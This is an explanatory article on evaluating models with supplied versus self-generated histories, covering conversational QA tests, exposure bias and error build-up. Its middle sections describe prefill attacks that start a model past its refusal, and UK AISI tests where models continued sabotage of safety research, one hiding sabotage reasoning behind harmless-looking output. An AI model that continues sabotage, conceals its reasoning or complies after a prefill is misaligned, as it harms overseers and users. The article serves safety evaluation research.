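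Later work supports the finding. *Evaluating EEG-to-text models through noise-based performance analysis* (2025) reports that many such models perform at least as well on noise as on EEG. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight models and found no statistically detectable difference on the standard recordings. They blame the data as well as the tests, because EEG signals for the same sentence vary greatly from day to day. They had two volunteers imagine the same sentences up to 16 times over several days, and trained models to match a numerical representation of each sentence's meaning instead of its words. The correlation with the correct representation was 0.17 for the best model on EEG and 0.07 on noise. This suggests that the recordings contain some usable information, but a test with two participants and repeated sentences does not show that models can decode new thoughts.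 On the same data, ordinary word-overlap scores without teacher forcing still barely differed between EEG and noise.

### Conversations with people

In a conversation, the history includes whole earlier answers, and a tester can supply those too. Until about 2021, this was the standard way to test systems that answer a series of questions about a passage. The test set QuAC consists of conversations in which one person asks questions about a passage without seeing it, and a second person answers with extracts from it. To score a system on the fifth question, the tester gave it the first four questions and the second person's answers.

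Li, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Ditch the Gold Standard*, had people talk to the systems instead. The four systems were all small by current standards. One was a plain system built on the language model BERT, and the other three, GraphFlow, HAM and ExCorD, were more elaborate. Paid workers asked each system 8 to 12 questions about a passage they could not see, then read the passage and marked the answers. Two more workers checked the marks. This produced 1,446 conversations with 15,059 questions. Li and colleagues also reran the automatic test with each system's own answers in the history.

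| Test | BERT | GraphFlow | HAM | ExCorD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions, correct history (F1) | 63.2 | 64.9 | 65.4 | 67.7 |
| Fixed questions, own history (F1) | 54.6 | 49.6 | 57.2 | 61.2 |
| Live conversations (% correct) | 82.6 | 81.0 | 87.8 | 87.9 |

Accuracy and F1 are different scales, so only the models' ranking can be compared between the last row and the others. GraphFlow scored higher than BERT with correct history but lower in live conversations, where ExCorD's lead over HAM also almost disappeared.

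The live result is less clear than it looks, because people asked the systems different mixes of questions. The passage did not contain the answer to 34.6% of the questions people asked BERT, compared with 20.6% for GraphFlow. BERT was better at recognising these unanswerable questions (95.2% correct, against 72.5% for GraphFlow), while GraphFlow was better at the rest (83.2% against 75.9%). If each system's accuracy on each kind of question stayed the same, GraphFlow would win by 81.0% to 79.9% when both received GraphFlow's mix, and BERT would win by 82.6% to 79.5% when both received BERT's. BERT would lead whenever more than about 24% of the questions were unanswerable.

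In a sense, the systems produced this mix themselves. GraphFlow less often declined to answer, and Li and colleagues suggest that this gave people more to ask about. A supporter of own-history testing can reply that a system's effect on the conversation is part of its performance. Still, the live test alone cannot show that GraphFlow handles its own mistakes badly. The middle row is better evidence for that, because it uses the same questions as the top row and changes only the answers in the history. GraphFlow lost 15.3 points and BERT lost 8.6, which was enough to reverse their order.

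### Follow-up questions that no longer fit

The middle row also has a problem, which Li and colleagues raise themselves. The person who wrote the fifth question had just read a human's answer to the fourth, so the fifth question may no longer make sense once the system's answer replaces the human's. In one conversation, the opening question asks for a band's first song, and the reference answer is "Punch in the Face". The system replied that it could not answer. The next question was "How did it fare?", and the history no longer shows what "it" refers to.

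In a sample of 100 conversations with ExCorD, the best of the four systems, 23% of the questions became invalid in this way. Of those, 44% had a pronoun or description with nothing to refer to, and 39% did not follow from the conversation, such as a question about a mumps diagnosis that the system had never mentioned. For the remaining 17%, the correct answer had changed.

Some of these failures are not the system's fault. Among the questions with a lost reference, 37% followed an answer that was correct but different from the human's, which often happens with questions like "What else is interesting?". A system can answer such a question well and then lose marks because the next question refers to the human's answer.

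Li and colleagues address this by rewriting the questions automatically. A separate program works out what each pronoun refers to, once with the human's answers in the history and once with the system's. If the two results differ, the program replaces the pronoun with the name from the human's version. "How did it fare?" would become a question about "Punch in the Face". When Li and colleagues checked 100 conversations by hand, the program had found 72% of the invalid questions, and 72% of the questions it flagged were invalid. It rewrote 68% of the correctly flagged questions properly, so it fixed about half of all the invalid questions. One failed rewrite was "Did they arrest Phillip Harvey Spector for doing pulled?".

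They also tried replacing invalid questions with versions that people had written to stand alone. These tended to be long, with extra details that confused the systems, and in most comparisons the results from them agreed less well with the live results than those from the automatic rewrites did. Rewriting changed the scores by at most 1.4 points and left the order of the four systems the same, so the invalid questions are unlikely to explain GraphFlow's fall. But when two systems were compared on each passage, no automatic method, including rewriting, gave the same winner as the live conversations more than 70% of the time.

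Rewriting also gives up some of the control that fixed text provides. Each system answers its own version of the test, and the further its answers depart from the human's, the more its questions change. Comparing two systems' scores question by question therefore controls for difficulty less reliably. The scores also depend on the program that does the rewriting. And a rewritten question can reveal the correct answer to the one before it, as "Punch in the Face" does here, which brings back a little of the teacher forcing that the method was meant to remove.

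Tests of current chatbots face the same choice. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of multi-turn tests, classes the widely used MT-Bench family as largely static, meaning that a model's reply doesn't affect what the user asks next. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) uses a more controlled method. It edits a model's own earlier replies and compares the outcome with an unedited replay of the same conversation. Live conversations avoid invalid questions, but they are hard to reuse. People asked the 15,059 questions in response to the four systems' answers, so the developer of a fifth system would have to recruit people and start again.

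## The case for writing part of the model's answer for it

A tester who lets a model write its own history sees only the situations the model gets into by itself. That is enough to find common failures, such as wrong answers about a passage, but not rare ones. If a model does something dangerous once in a million replies, the tester would need about three million replies for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A service that generates a hundred million replies a day would produce about a hundred such replies daily.

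Waiting for rare behaviour has so far yielded little. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. (UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.) They confirmed no instances. But even if 300 independent trials produce no sabotage, the true rate could still be about 1% at the usual 95% confidence. A developer also can't tell from zero counts for all four models which one is closest to misbehaving.

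An evaluator who writes the rare opening into the model's reply doesn't have to wait for the model to produce it. The model continues from there, and the evaluator can repeat this as often as necessary. If the model goes on to comply 40% of the time, the evaluator can estimate that rate to within about 10 percentage points from a hundred continuations. The method also shares a feature with each of the other two views, since every model starts from the same text and then writes its own continuation.

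### Starting a model past its refusal

In a prefill attack, someone writes the start of a model's reply so that the model goes on to answer a request it would normally refuse. The attack often works because refusal training acts mostly on the first few tokens of a reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) calls this shallow safety alignment. Safety researchers use the same technique as a measurement.

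Researchers gave 330 harmful instructions to two small open models, each in a base version and a chat version trained to refuse. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with one of two stock phrases 96.1% of the time. Its base version gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions, but when the researchers started its reply with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model could already continue a refusal, so the chat version's training had to teach it little beyond the first words.

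The chain rule shows what this can hide. For a request x and a harmful answer h of n tokens,

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂ … hₙ | x, h₁)

Training can bring the product to zero by reducing only the first factor, leaving the second at 1. Such a model would appear perfectly safe if it wrote its whole reply, but completely unsafe if a tester supplied h₁. Llama-2-7B-Chat was a less extreme case. It almost never gave a harmful reply by itself, but it did so 42.1% of the time after five tokens of a harmful answer and 57.0% after 40.

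### Depth along whose text?

Qi and colleagues also measured how far into a reply the effect of training reaches. At each position k they computed the KL divergence between the two versions' predictions for the next token:

Dₖ = KL( chat(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁), base(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) )

The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later, for both Llama and Gemma. But neither model wrote the text y, which consisted of harmful answers to the 330 instructions from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused such requests. The low values at later positions therefore mean that, given a good part of a harmful answer, the chat model continues it much as the base model would. The chat model's own replies hardly ever contain so much of a harmful answer, so these cases would carry almost no weight in a KL divergence averaged over its own text.

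In the same paper, Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and compared it with the original on answers that the fine-tuned model wrote. The difference between the two models was again largest at the earliest tokens, and six training steps were enough to raise the rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%. So the pattern does not depend on GPT-3.5's style, although both sets of answers complied with harmful requests.

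The pattern depends on what training teaches a model to write first. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess a request, state a decision, and then respond. Its divergence from the version without this training extended across the assessment, peaked near the decision token, and faded afterwards.

### Why training stops at the opening

Training rarely teaches a model to stop partway through a harmful answer, partly because the people who write example replies hardly ever start with harmful text and then refuse. Reinforcement learning doesn't fill this gap, because it scores replies that the model wrote itself. Once a model nearly always opens with a refusal, it rarely produces the harmful openings that training could penalise it for continuing. For the same reason, a tester who only samples the model's own replies will rarely see what it does after such an opening.

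*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason. When training raises the probability of a token, the push on that token's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it, so the push is 0.9 for a token at 0.1 but only 0.01 for a token at 0.99. After "I cannot", a base model already gives high probability to most of the rest of a refusal, so training changes little there. Lyu and colleagues prove that if the base model is nearly certain of every token beyond some position, and the training steps are small enough, its predictions beyond that position stay close to what they were before training.

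Real models are less certain than that. In the two Llama base models the paper examines, the probability of the actual next token rose steeply over the first positions and then levelled off at around 0.5. At that probability, training can still push on a token with about half the maximum strength. The theorem explains why training affects the opening tokens more, but it doesn't show that training must leave the later ones unchanged.

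### Where the refusal signal is lost

A model that complies after a prefill might have failed to detect that the request was harmful, or it might have detected this and continued anyway. The results of two 2026 studies of model internals favour the second explanation.

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, trained a probe to tell harmful requests from harmless ones and applied it to several small models. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a short prefill cut refusals from 100% to 3%. The requests the model then complied with had an average harm score of 0.975 out of 1, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests. Kwon read these scores at the last token of the request, before the reply begins, so the prefill could not have affected them. They show that the model represented the requests as harmful, but not what happened to that information later.

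Kwon added the harm signal back into the activations during the reply. Adding it over the first half of the response window brought refusals back to 42%, about as much as adding it throughout (41%). Adding it over the second half restored only 6%, even at double strength. Some of the recovery probably comes from disrupting the activations, since in a related test a random signal of the same size restored 14%, compared with 48% for the harm signal.

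Kwon also ran a control on a base model, which has no refusal training for a prefill to overcome. Blocking attention from the early part of its response to the prefill cut harmful content from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. Much of a prefill's effect therefore seems to come from a language model's ordinary tendency to continue the text it is given.

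Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, tracked the signals through the prefill. At each token, they scored how strongly the activations related to refusal words, such as "sorry", and harm words, such as "dangerous". Both signals weakened as the prefill went on. By its end, the refusal signal had fallen to the level typical of harmless requests, while the harm signal was still detectable. They then built a defence that records both signals just before the reply starts and raises the refusal signal whenever it falls too low. On three models, success rates for short prefills fell from between 54% and 89% to at most 3.8%. With 500 inserted tokens, they fell from between 83% and 94% to at most 2.5%. The defence was less effective on a fourth model, where 11.5% of the long prefills still succeeded on the one test set reported for it.

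Those results support the explanation better for Llama than for Gemma. When the researchers topped up random directions instead, nearly half of the short prefills still succeeded on Llama, but only 0.3% did on Gemma. The defence's success on Gemma is therefore weak evidence about the refusal signal in particular.

Like prefills, attacks that alter only the user's request can weaken this signal. Coalson and Hong (2026) studied such attacks in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* and found that removing a single refusal feature from the activations was enough to disable refusal in four models. They trained models to refuse by several independent routes, which cut the average success rate of six request-only attacks to 1.6%.

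### How far training restores it

The direct remedy is to train on the missing histories. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples in which a refusal interrupts a harmful answer. The rate of harmful continuations fell from 42–57% to 2.8–4.5%, and the model diverged more from the base model at later tokens. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) taught four small models to go back and replace a harmful passage in their own reply. On Qi and colleagues' harmful answers, the rate fell from 61–77% to about 6%. The base versions had rates of 82–92%, so ordinary chat training had lowered the rate by only 15 to 22 points.

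Such figures hold for histories like those in the training. Lyu and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat three kinds of extra training and tested each version with harmful text at the start of a reply and with harmful text partway through a refusal. The ranges cover inserted passages of 25 to 100 tokens (harmful continuations in percent):

| Extra training | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text later, in a refusal |
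|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3 to 84.3 | 76.6 to 85.8 |
| Refusals after a harmful opening | 3.8 to 20.9 | 18.4 to 34.3 |
| Refusals after harmful text at any point | 6.5 to 21.2 | 2.7 to 5.9 |

Training on harmful openings helped with later insertions too, but much less. In every row, the rate also rose as the inserted text got longer. An evaluator who tested the model in the middle row only with short prefills at the start of its replies would put the rate near 4%, although it exceeds 30% with other placements and lengths.

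### What the prefill attack rate leaves out

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, define the prefill attack rate as the compliance that a prefill adds:

PAR = P(comply | x, p) − P(comply | x)

In one paper, two models were trained so that, after every token of a prefill, the next prediction resembled the one the model would have made at the start of its reply. The compliance rate fell from 52% to 0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 36% to 0% for Gemma-3-27B, though the paper elsewhere gives Gemma's starting rate as 52%. The test used 50 pairs of requests and prefills, and a model that still complied 5% of the time would have about an 8% chance of never complying in the test.

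A related method, which is meant to match the model's internal activations with and without the prefill, left Llama at 50% and raised Gemma to 80%. The method compares activations over the request, and a prefill cannot change those activations, so there was no difference to correct.

Because the rate is a difference, a model that complies with 90% of harmful requests with or without a prefill has a rate of zero. A paper therefore needs to report compliance both with and without the prefill.

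A larger omission is the chance that the model would ever write the opening itself. Its natural rate of compliance is a sum over all possible openings o:

P(comply | x) = Σ P(o | x) × P(comply | x, o)

A prefill test measures P(comply | x, o), the probability that a model complies with a request x when its reply starts with an opening o that the evaluator chose. It doesn't measure P(o | x), the probability that the model writes that opening itself. If a model writes the opening once in a million replies and then complies 40% of the time, the prefill attack succeeds 40% of the time, but replies with that opening add only 0.000001 × 0.4, or four in ten million, to the model's compliance rate without a prefill.

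The two measures can even rank models in opposite orders. Here is an invented pair for which the opening is the only path to compliance:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of writing the opening | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Compliance after the opening | 40% | 10% |
| Prefill attack rate | 40.0% | 9.9% |
| Natural rate | 4 in 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

A looks four times as bad as B under a prefill, but B complies 2,500 times as often when left alone.

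The multiplication is exact as long as the tokens are the same, whoever wrote them. But evaluators seldom use the opening that the tested model would have written. Gautam and colleagues, for instance, had a modified Gemma model write 23 prefills for each request. They measured average compliance over these prefills, which the tested model might write with quite different frequencies or hardly ever.

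With an open model, the tester can use teacher forcing to calculate the missing factor, which is the probability that the model would write a particular opening itself. For example, five tokens at about 6.3% each have a combined probability of about one in a million. The tester can then estimate how much that opening contributes to the natural rate, even if the contribution is far too small to observe by sampling. This estimate is only a lower limit on the natural rate, because the model can begin to comply in many different words, and each wording adds a small amount.

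### When the conditional rate matters anyway

If an outsider can write the opening of a model's answer (a prefill), it no longer matters how likely the model was to write that opening itself. Anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) can do this, because they control all the text the model is fed. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tried more than 20 prefill strategies and found all the major open-weight models they tested vulnerable. Some reasoning models resisted generic prefills but not ones tailored to them.

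When a model stays on a company's servers, outsiders can write the start of its reply only if the company allows it. In 2024 Qi and colleagues noted that Anthropic offered prefilling for Claude, which lets users write the first words of a reply. Anthropic's API now rejects prefills for models later than Claude 4.5, so it matters more how likely those models are to produce a bad opening on their own.

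The conditional rate also matters when a model is fairly likely to write the opening itself. Raising the sampling temperature can make unlikely openings more likely, because it evens out the probabilities of the possible tokens before the program draws one. At a temperature of 2, the program takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. If there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.0001, the less likely one rises to about 0.01. Many programs discard the least likely tokens, which limits the effect.

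Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, measured this on seven open models without inserting any text into their answers. They took the requests that each model refused when it always chose the most likely next token, then sampled ten replies to each at a temperature of 2. Depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of those requests received at least one coherent reply that was not a refusal. Not all of these replies were harmful, because the test sets also contain harmless requests that sound dangerous, which models sometimes refuse by mistake. Even so, non-refusing openings are not rare at this setting for a user who can ask ten times.

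A model's behavior after such an opening then affects ordinary use. Qi and colleagues got harmful replies to 54.9% of their instructions by varying the sampling settings, again without inserting any text. Recovery training cut this to 11.3%. Some of the improvement may come from fewer harmful openings rather than better recovery, since half of the training examples contained no harmful opening.

### Placing a model midway through sabotage

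Evaluators can apply the same idea to longer tasks, in which a model plans, runs code and writes files over many steps. They insert a whole record of earlier work and test whether the model continues a misaligned course of action or stops.

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes two tests in which the model works as a research agent inside a leading AI company. There are 297 scenarios, which differ in the purpose of the research, its methods, and whether it threatens the tested model's continued operation. In the unprompted test, the model carries out the whole task itself, and the evaluators check whether it sabotages the research. In the continuation test, a separate model first generates realistic records of sabotage, including the reasoning behind it. The evaluators cut these records off at various points and give them to the tested model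 as its own earlier work. Language models, with human review, then grade whether the tested model exposes and corrects the problem or actively continues the sabotage.

| Model | Unprompted sabotage | Actively continued sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | none | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | none | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | none | 0% |

The graders flagged a few unprompted cases, but human reviewers attributed these to grading errors. Only the continuation test could distinguish the four models. It also gave the evaluators sabotage to examine, which they needed in order to compare the models' reasoning with their visible output. When the history contained reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, the two disagreed in 65% of cases, with the model reasoning about sabotage while presenting its work as harmless. The figure was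 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI does not know the cause.

The 7% is a conditional rate, like compliance after a prefill. It applies only once sabotage is under way, so it doesn't estimate how often Mythos Preview would start. A developer also can't multiply it by a guessed starting rate to get an overall rate, because another model wrote the records. If Mythos Preview began to sabotage a project itself, it would leave a different history, and it might continue from that history far more or less often than 7% of the time.

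UK AISI therefore calls this evidence "less direct" than the unprompted test, but gives two reasons for collecting it. First, when several models share a company's work, one may inherit a task that another has already sabotaged. The conditional rate is then close to what the company needs to know, because the chance of inheriting a sabotaged task depends on the other model. Second, models that continue sabotage might also be more likely to start it in situations the unprompted test does not cover. That would make the continuation test a useful warning sign even for a model working alone, but UK AISI says the relationship is still unclear.

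Both tests also rely on the models behaving as they would in deployment, but all four, when asked, could reliably tell the scenarios from real deployment data. In the continuation test, a model may also recognise that it didn't write the inserted turns, a weakness that Wang and colleagues raise for prefills in general.

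## Do mistakes in the history build up?

Teacher forcing inflated the scores of edited models on answers only a few tokens long. In a reply of a thousand tokens, or a task with a hundred steps, one early mistake could affect everything after it. If each mistake makes further mistakes more likely, a score measured on correct histories will greatly overstate how well the model does on long outputs, but if models recover within a few tokens, the overstatement will be small.

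### The first statements of the problem

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, warned that a model's early mistakes become part of its input and "can be quickly amplified", because they may put the model in a situation that never occurred in training. They proposed scheduled sampling, which gradually raises the share of the model's own tokens in the history from zero during training. On image captions, this raised the BLEU-4 score, which measures overlap with human captions in sequences of up to four words, from 28.8 to 30.6. Using the model's own tokens from the start lowered the score to 11.2, because a model that can't yet write captions learns little from its own attempts.

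As a control in the same paper, Bengio and colleagues inserted random words instead of the model's own, and the score still rose to 29.2. That increase is about a fifth of the full gain. On CIDEr, another measure of caption quality, random words produced about half of the full gain. So part of the benefit came from training on imperfect histories of any kind, not from practice with the model's own mistakes.

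Later that year, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, named the problem exposure bias and pointed out a flaw in scheduled sampling. The history may contain the model's words, but the target is still the next word of the reference. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", training pushes it to write "walk" again. The paper's method, MIXER, lets the model write more and more of the sentence as training goes on and rewards the whole sentence with the score used in the final test. It beat ordinary training on summarisation, translation and captioning. However, MIXER changed both the histories and the training goal, so its success doesn't show how much damage exposure bias had done.

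### How fast errors could grow

Researchers in robotics had already worked out how bad the problem could get in imitation learning, where a learner copies what an expert does in each situation, for example by watching someone drive. If the expert never leaves the road, the learner gets no examples of how to get back onto it. Teacher forcing has the same setup. Human writers are the expert, the text so far is the situation, and the next token is the action.

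Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Let ε be the learner's average chance of a mistake in the situations the expert gets into, T the number of steps, and J the expected total cost, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

Over T steps, the learner leaves the expert's path with probability at most Tε. After that, it could be wrong at every remaining step, and there are at most T of those, so the expected number of mistakes is at most T²ε.

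The bound is much lower if ε is the chance of a mistake in the situations that the learner itself gets into:

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the cost is the number of disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1.

With an error rate of 0.01 and 100 steps, the first bound allows 100 × 100 × 0.01 = 100 extra mistakes, and the second allows 100 × 0.01 = 1. The first figure is no limit at all, since there are only 100 steps. It is a worst case that assumes nothing about what the learner does after a mistake, and that is what matters most. Suppose that a model goes wrong 1% of the time after a correct step, and that once it is wrong, it has a fixed chance of being right again at the next step:

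| Chance of recovering at each step | Expected wrong steps out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.9 |
| 10% | 8.4 |
| 1% | 28.7 |
| 0% | 37.2 |

The 1% row matches an example that Ross and colleagues cite, in which a model predicts each output from the previous one. In the bottom row, errors at first grow almost as fast as the square of the task's length, from 0.53 expected wrong steps in a 10-step task to 1.97 in a 20-step task. With a 50% chance of recovery, doubling the length roughly doubles the errors.

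All five models would get the same score under teacher forcing. The history is always correct, so the test measures the 1% error rate but not whether a model can recover from a mistake.

DAgger, a method from Ross and colleagues, aims to lower the learner's error rate on its own histories. The learner acts, the expert supplies the right action in each situation the learner reaches, and the learner is retrained on all the data so far. The method's guarantee is useful only if u stays small, which requires that the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps. If a mistake does lasting damage, u can grow with T, and the second bound is then no better than the first.

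Under stronger assumptions, the expert's histories alone can be enough. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) considers a learner that trains with log loss, uses the same parameters at every step and can represent the expert exactly. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's grows only linearly with length for a given number of demonstrations. Language models meet the first two conditions, but people don't always choose the same next word. For experts that vary their actions, Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth is unavoidable in general, but that growth is linear if the learner's mistakes are recoverable in roughly the sense that u measures.

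### Errors in GPT-2's own text

*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) tested the theory on the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The model continued 20,000 Wikipedia passages, up to a length of 512 tokens. A copy of GPT-2 with extra training on Wikipedia served as the expert, and the error at each step was how much higher GPT-2's log loss was than the expert's, on average.

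When GPT-2 always chose the most likely token, it accumulated 61% more error than it would have if mistakes did not build up. The excess was 39% with ordinary sampling and 25% with sampling at a temperature of 1.2. The method of choosing tokens doesn't affect a model's error on correct histories, so these differences must come from the histories that each method produces. When GPT-2 always chose the most likely token, it could get stuck in a loop, as when it wrote "The blockade was broken on 23 December by the British and the Americans" over and over.

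Log loss on correct text poorly predicted GPT-2's error per step on histories it had generated itself. Across text lengths, the correlation between the two was only 0.40, compared with 0.9997 between log loss and the error per step on correct histories.

Arora and colleagues describe the growth of the total error as near-quadratic. The curve may have that shape, but mistakes led to far fewer further mistakes than the quadratic bound permits. At 512 tokens, the bound allows about 500 times the error there would be without build-up, and GPT-2 had at most 1.7 times that error with any method. The measurement relies on the stand-in expert, whose predictions may be poor after the kind of text that GPT-2 produces in a loop.

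### Swapping the history

If a model's own mistakes do serious harm, replacing its text with real text should make the continuation much better. He et al. tested this by training a model on Wikipedia articles and having it continue four kinds of history. The last column gives the percentage by which the BLEU score was higher after real text, for histories of 20 to 60 tokens.

| History | Continuation, as He and colleagues judged it | Advantage of real text |
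|---|---|---|
| Real text from the test set | Baseline | |
| The model's own text | No noticeable difference | −0.2% to 0.3% |
| Real text with the words shuffled | Fairly good | 5.9% to 10.2% |
| Random tokens | Basic sentence structure | Not reported |

The advantage of real text over the model's own text did not grow with longer histories, as it should have if errors accumulated. Human raters scored the quality of continuations from 0 to 5. With 20 tokens of history, they gave 3.74 to continuations of real text and 3.72 to continuations of the model's own text. With 60 tokens, the scores were 3.61 and 3.59.

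The model also recovered when He and colleagues shuffled its history. They let it generate text for a while before measuring quality, and the longer it had been generating, the smaller the loss in quality. They call this self-recovery, and conclude that exposure bias may be an overestimated problem. A model's own mistakes seem mild compared with shuffled text, and too mild to take it outside what they call its "comfort zone".

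Recovery is not immediate, though. A comparison by He and colleagues measured how far a model's next-word predictions were from those of a larger model, which stood in for the true source of text. The tested model's predictions were almost 90% further away after shuffled text than after real text, but only 1% to 3% further after text it had generated itself.

A model that ignored its history altogether would pass these tests, a large gap that He and colleagues partly acknowledge. BLEU gives high scores to plausible phrases, whether or not they are true or follow from what came before. After a history of random tokens, the model went back to writing grammatical text, but the text did not make sense. For example, it wrote that a party official "had died that same day of mild cancer of the left foot".

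In *Rethinking Exposure Bias in Adversarial Language Modeling*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) reached the opposite conclusion by having models complete sentences. Quality fell as the given part of the sentence got longer, and fell faster for sentences from outside the training data. According to He and colleagues, this measures how well a model handles new text. Their objection seems right, because people had written the given part in both cases, so it contained none of the model's own mistakes.

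### Is teacher forcing to blame?

Schmidt argues that the fault lies in generalisation, which is how well a model extends what it learned to text it hasn't seen. With enough capacity and data, a model trained only on correct histories could still learn the distribution of its training text exactly. Its own text would then be indistinguishable from real text, leaving no mismatch to cause errors. Any mismatch in practice must therefore come from imperfect learning.

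On this view, methods such as scheduled sampling help because varied histories stop a model from relying too much on the exact wording of its training text. This fits the finding that random words improved captions even though they were not the model's own mistakes.

Schmidt's argument concerns the cause of exposure bias, not its size. No real model learns its training distribution perfectly, and two models that match it equally well on correct histories may behave very differently after a mistake, so testers still have to measure that behavior.

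### Running totals with planted errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied current chat models on a task where mistakes are easy to identify. The model receives a list of five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the user gives one word, and the model must add its number to a running total and reply with the result. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, without letting them reason before answering.

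Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

Such a decline does not by itself show that mistakes cause more mistakes. If a model has a constant chance p of getting each step right, and no mistake influences another, its chance of a perfect run of t steps is pᵗ. At 99% per step, that chance drops below one half after 69 steps and to 37% after 100.

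Sinha and colleagues therefore also scored each turn separately. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy on this measure would stay level if the model were equally likely to make a mistake on every turn, but it fell as the conversation went on.

The cause might have been the length of the conversation or the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with totals of their own, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, accuracy was still lower than at the first turn, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong totals rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text in the most likely way, and a conversation full of wrong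 totals is likely to continue with another one.

Larger models were more accurate over long histories than smaller ones, but they were no better at handling errors. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But their accuracy also dropped steadily as the researchers added mistakes, which a test using only correct histories would not have shown.

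In Qwen3 models that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason before each answer, this reasoning removed the effect of earlier mistakes. At turn 100, the models were as accurate with a completely wrong history as with a correct one. They did not refer to their earlier answers when reasoning, which may be why the mistakes in them did no harm.

Asking ordinary Gemma3 models to think step by step did not stop them from getting worse as errors increased, even when the researchers wrote matching reasoning into the history. Asking models to check their previous total first had mixed results, partly because the checks filled up the context and contained their own mistakes. Deleting all but the most recent turns worked better, but it suits only tasks like this one, where the model needs nothing from the past except the latest total.

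The model did not write the planted totals, and it might react differently to its own mistakes. More natural tasks provide weaker evidence. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed runs by AI agents and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. In some of them, the agent kept repeating an action that had already failed. In such cases, it is hard to tell whether the earlier mistake caused the later ones or the task was too difficult throughout.

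### Which part of a task fails

A model can also pass on an old mistake without making any new ones. Serval (2026) measured this in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* with a 400-step ledger task, using Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off. At each step the model receives a record with a short code and two numbers. It has to write a counter that goes up by one each time, copy the code and add the two numbers, or report a duplicate if the code has appeared before. The model's own answers stay in the history, and Serval scored each part separately over 20 runs.

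The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps. Mistakes in copying and adding showed no clear rise, at around 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Mistakes about duplicates increased about sixfold, from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

Most of that increase has an explanation other than a build-up of errors. Some codes in the second half had last appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier, and the model often missed those. It also reported new codes as duplicates 39 times in the second half, compared with once in the first. For codes that had appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier, it missed no more in the second half than in the first. The rise also remained when Serval counted only steps before a run's first mistake of any kind, although that count included just five late errors.

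Serval then planted a mistake in the counting, which had been perfect. Around step 100, it raised the counter in the model's latest answer by 10. In all 20 runs the model carried on counting from the wrong number, and it was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. When each new message included a reminder of the true count, the model returned to it within two steps in every run.

The model without the reminder made no new mistakes under Sinha and colleagues' scoring method, because it correctly added one each time, but every line was wrong under Serval's. This is the case in the bottom row of the earlier table, where one error makes all the remaining steps wrong. The counter would have got a perfect score on a teacher-forced test, so the effect of the error on later lines would have gone unnoticed.

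One reminder was not always enough. In a further experiment, Serval put irrelevant text before every message, which caused counter errors in 15 of 20 runs. A single reminder after the first error restored the counter for at least five steps in 8 of those 15 runs, but the counter later went wrong again in 4 of the 8. All of these results come from one small model and a very simple kind of counting, so the rates may not carry over to other models.

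### Recovering fluency and recovering the right answer

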